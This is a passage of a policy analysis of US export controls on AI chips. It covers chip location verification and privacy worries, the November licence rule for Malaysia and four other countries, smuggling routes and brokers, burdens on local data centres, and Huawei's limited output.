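Fist and Grunewald also thought that inspections would disturb data centres very little, because operators already replace failed chips far more often than BIS would ask to inspect one. Privacy is a more serious concern. With a registry, American officials would know how much computing power every foreign customer has. A delay measurement gives only a rough position, but software that also collects data from servers may reveal more, and customers have to trust the manufacturer's account of what it sends back. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned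 Nvidia over fears that the H20, a slower chip made for China, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Customers elsewhere may have the same fear, though the text that Rehman quotes requires a way to verify location, not a way to shut chips down remotely.

### The licence rule for five countries

The November rule that requires a licence for Malaysia and four other countries includes a conditional 30-day grace period for some goods already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster. The licence requirement creates a record of who was supposed to receive the chips, though it does not detect diversion by itself. A large purchase without a licence is now grounds for suspicion, as any Iranian purchase of listed goods outside the nuclear deal's procurement channel was.

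Smugglers may move to other countries. C4ADS found three on the routes to China. Malaysia is now on the list and Vietnam falls under an older requirement that the rule restores, but neither covers India. Smugglers might also use the exemption for companies with American parents, since Janford Realtor, Hao Global and Earthmade Computer were all American. The exporters' reports would at least give BIS the buyers' names.

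Honest companies in the five countries bear much of the burden. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) quotes banking executives as saying that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. That was on 13 November, before the rule appeared, so the smuggling investigations and the prospect of new controls were enough to worry lenders. *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) warns that costs may rise for Thai data centres and that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The United States depends on Malaysian customs officers to open shipments, and governments that see the rule as favouring American business may be less willing to help enforce it.

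In 2023, Fist and Grunewald suggested a lighter system, in which BIS would normally approve large exports but require the seller to visit the buyer's premises. A buyer would need only one approval for any number of chips. This would burden honest companies less, but it relies on the visit to detect diversion. According to Epoch AI, a broker known as William arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch still counts 2,400 chips from William's deals as diverted.

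Chip companies also warn that strict controls will drive customers to Chinese suppliers, but at present rates of production that would take years. A data centre operator in Johor who dislikes Nvidia's tracking software has few other places to buy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's output of AI computing capacity in 2026 will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and projects that the share will fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.
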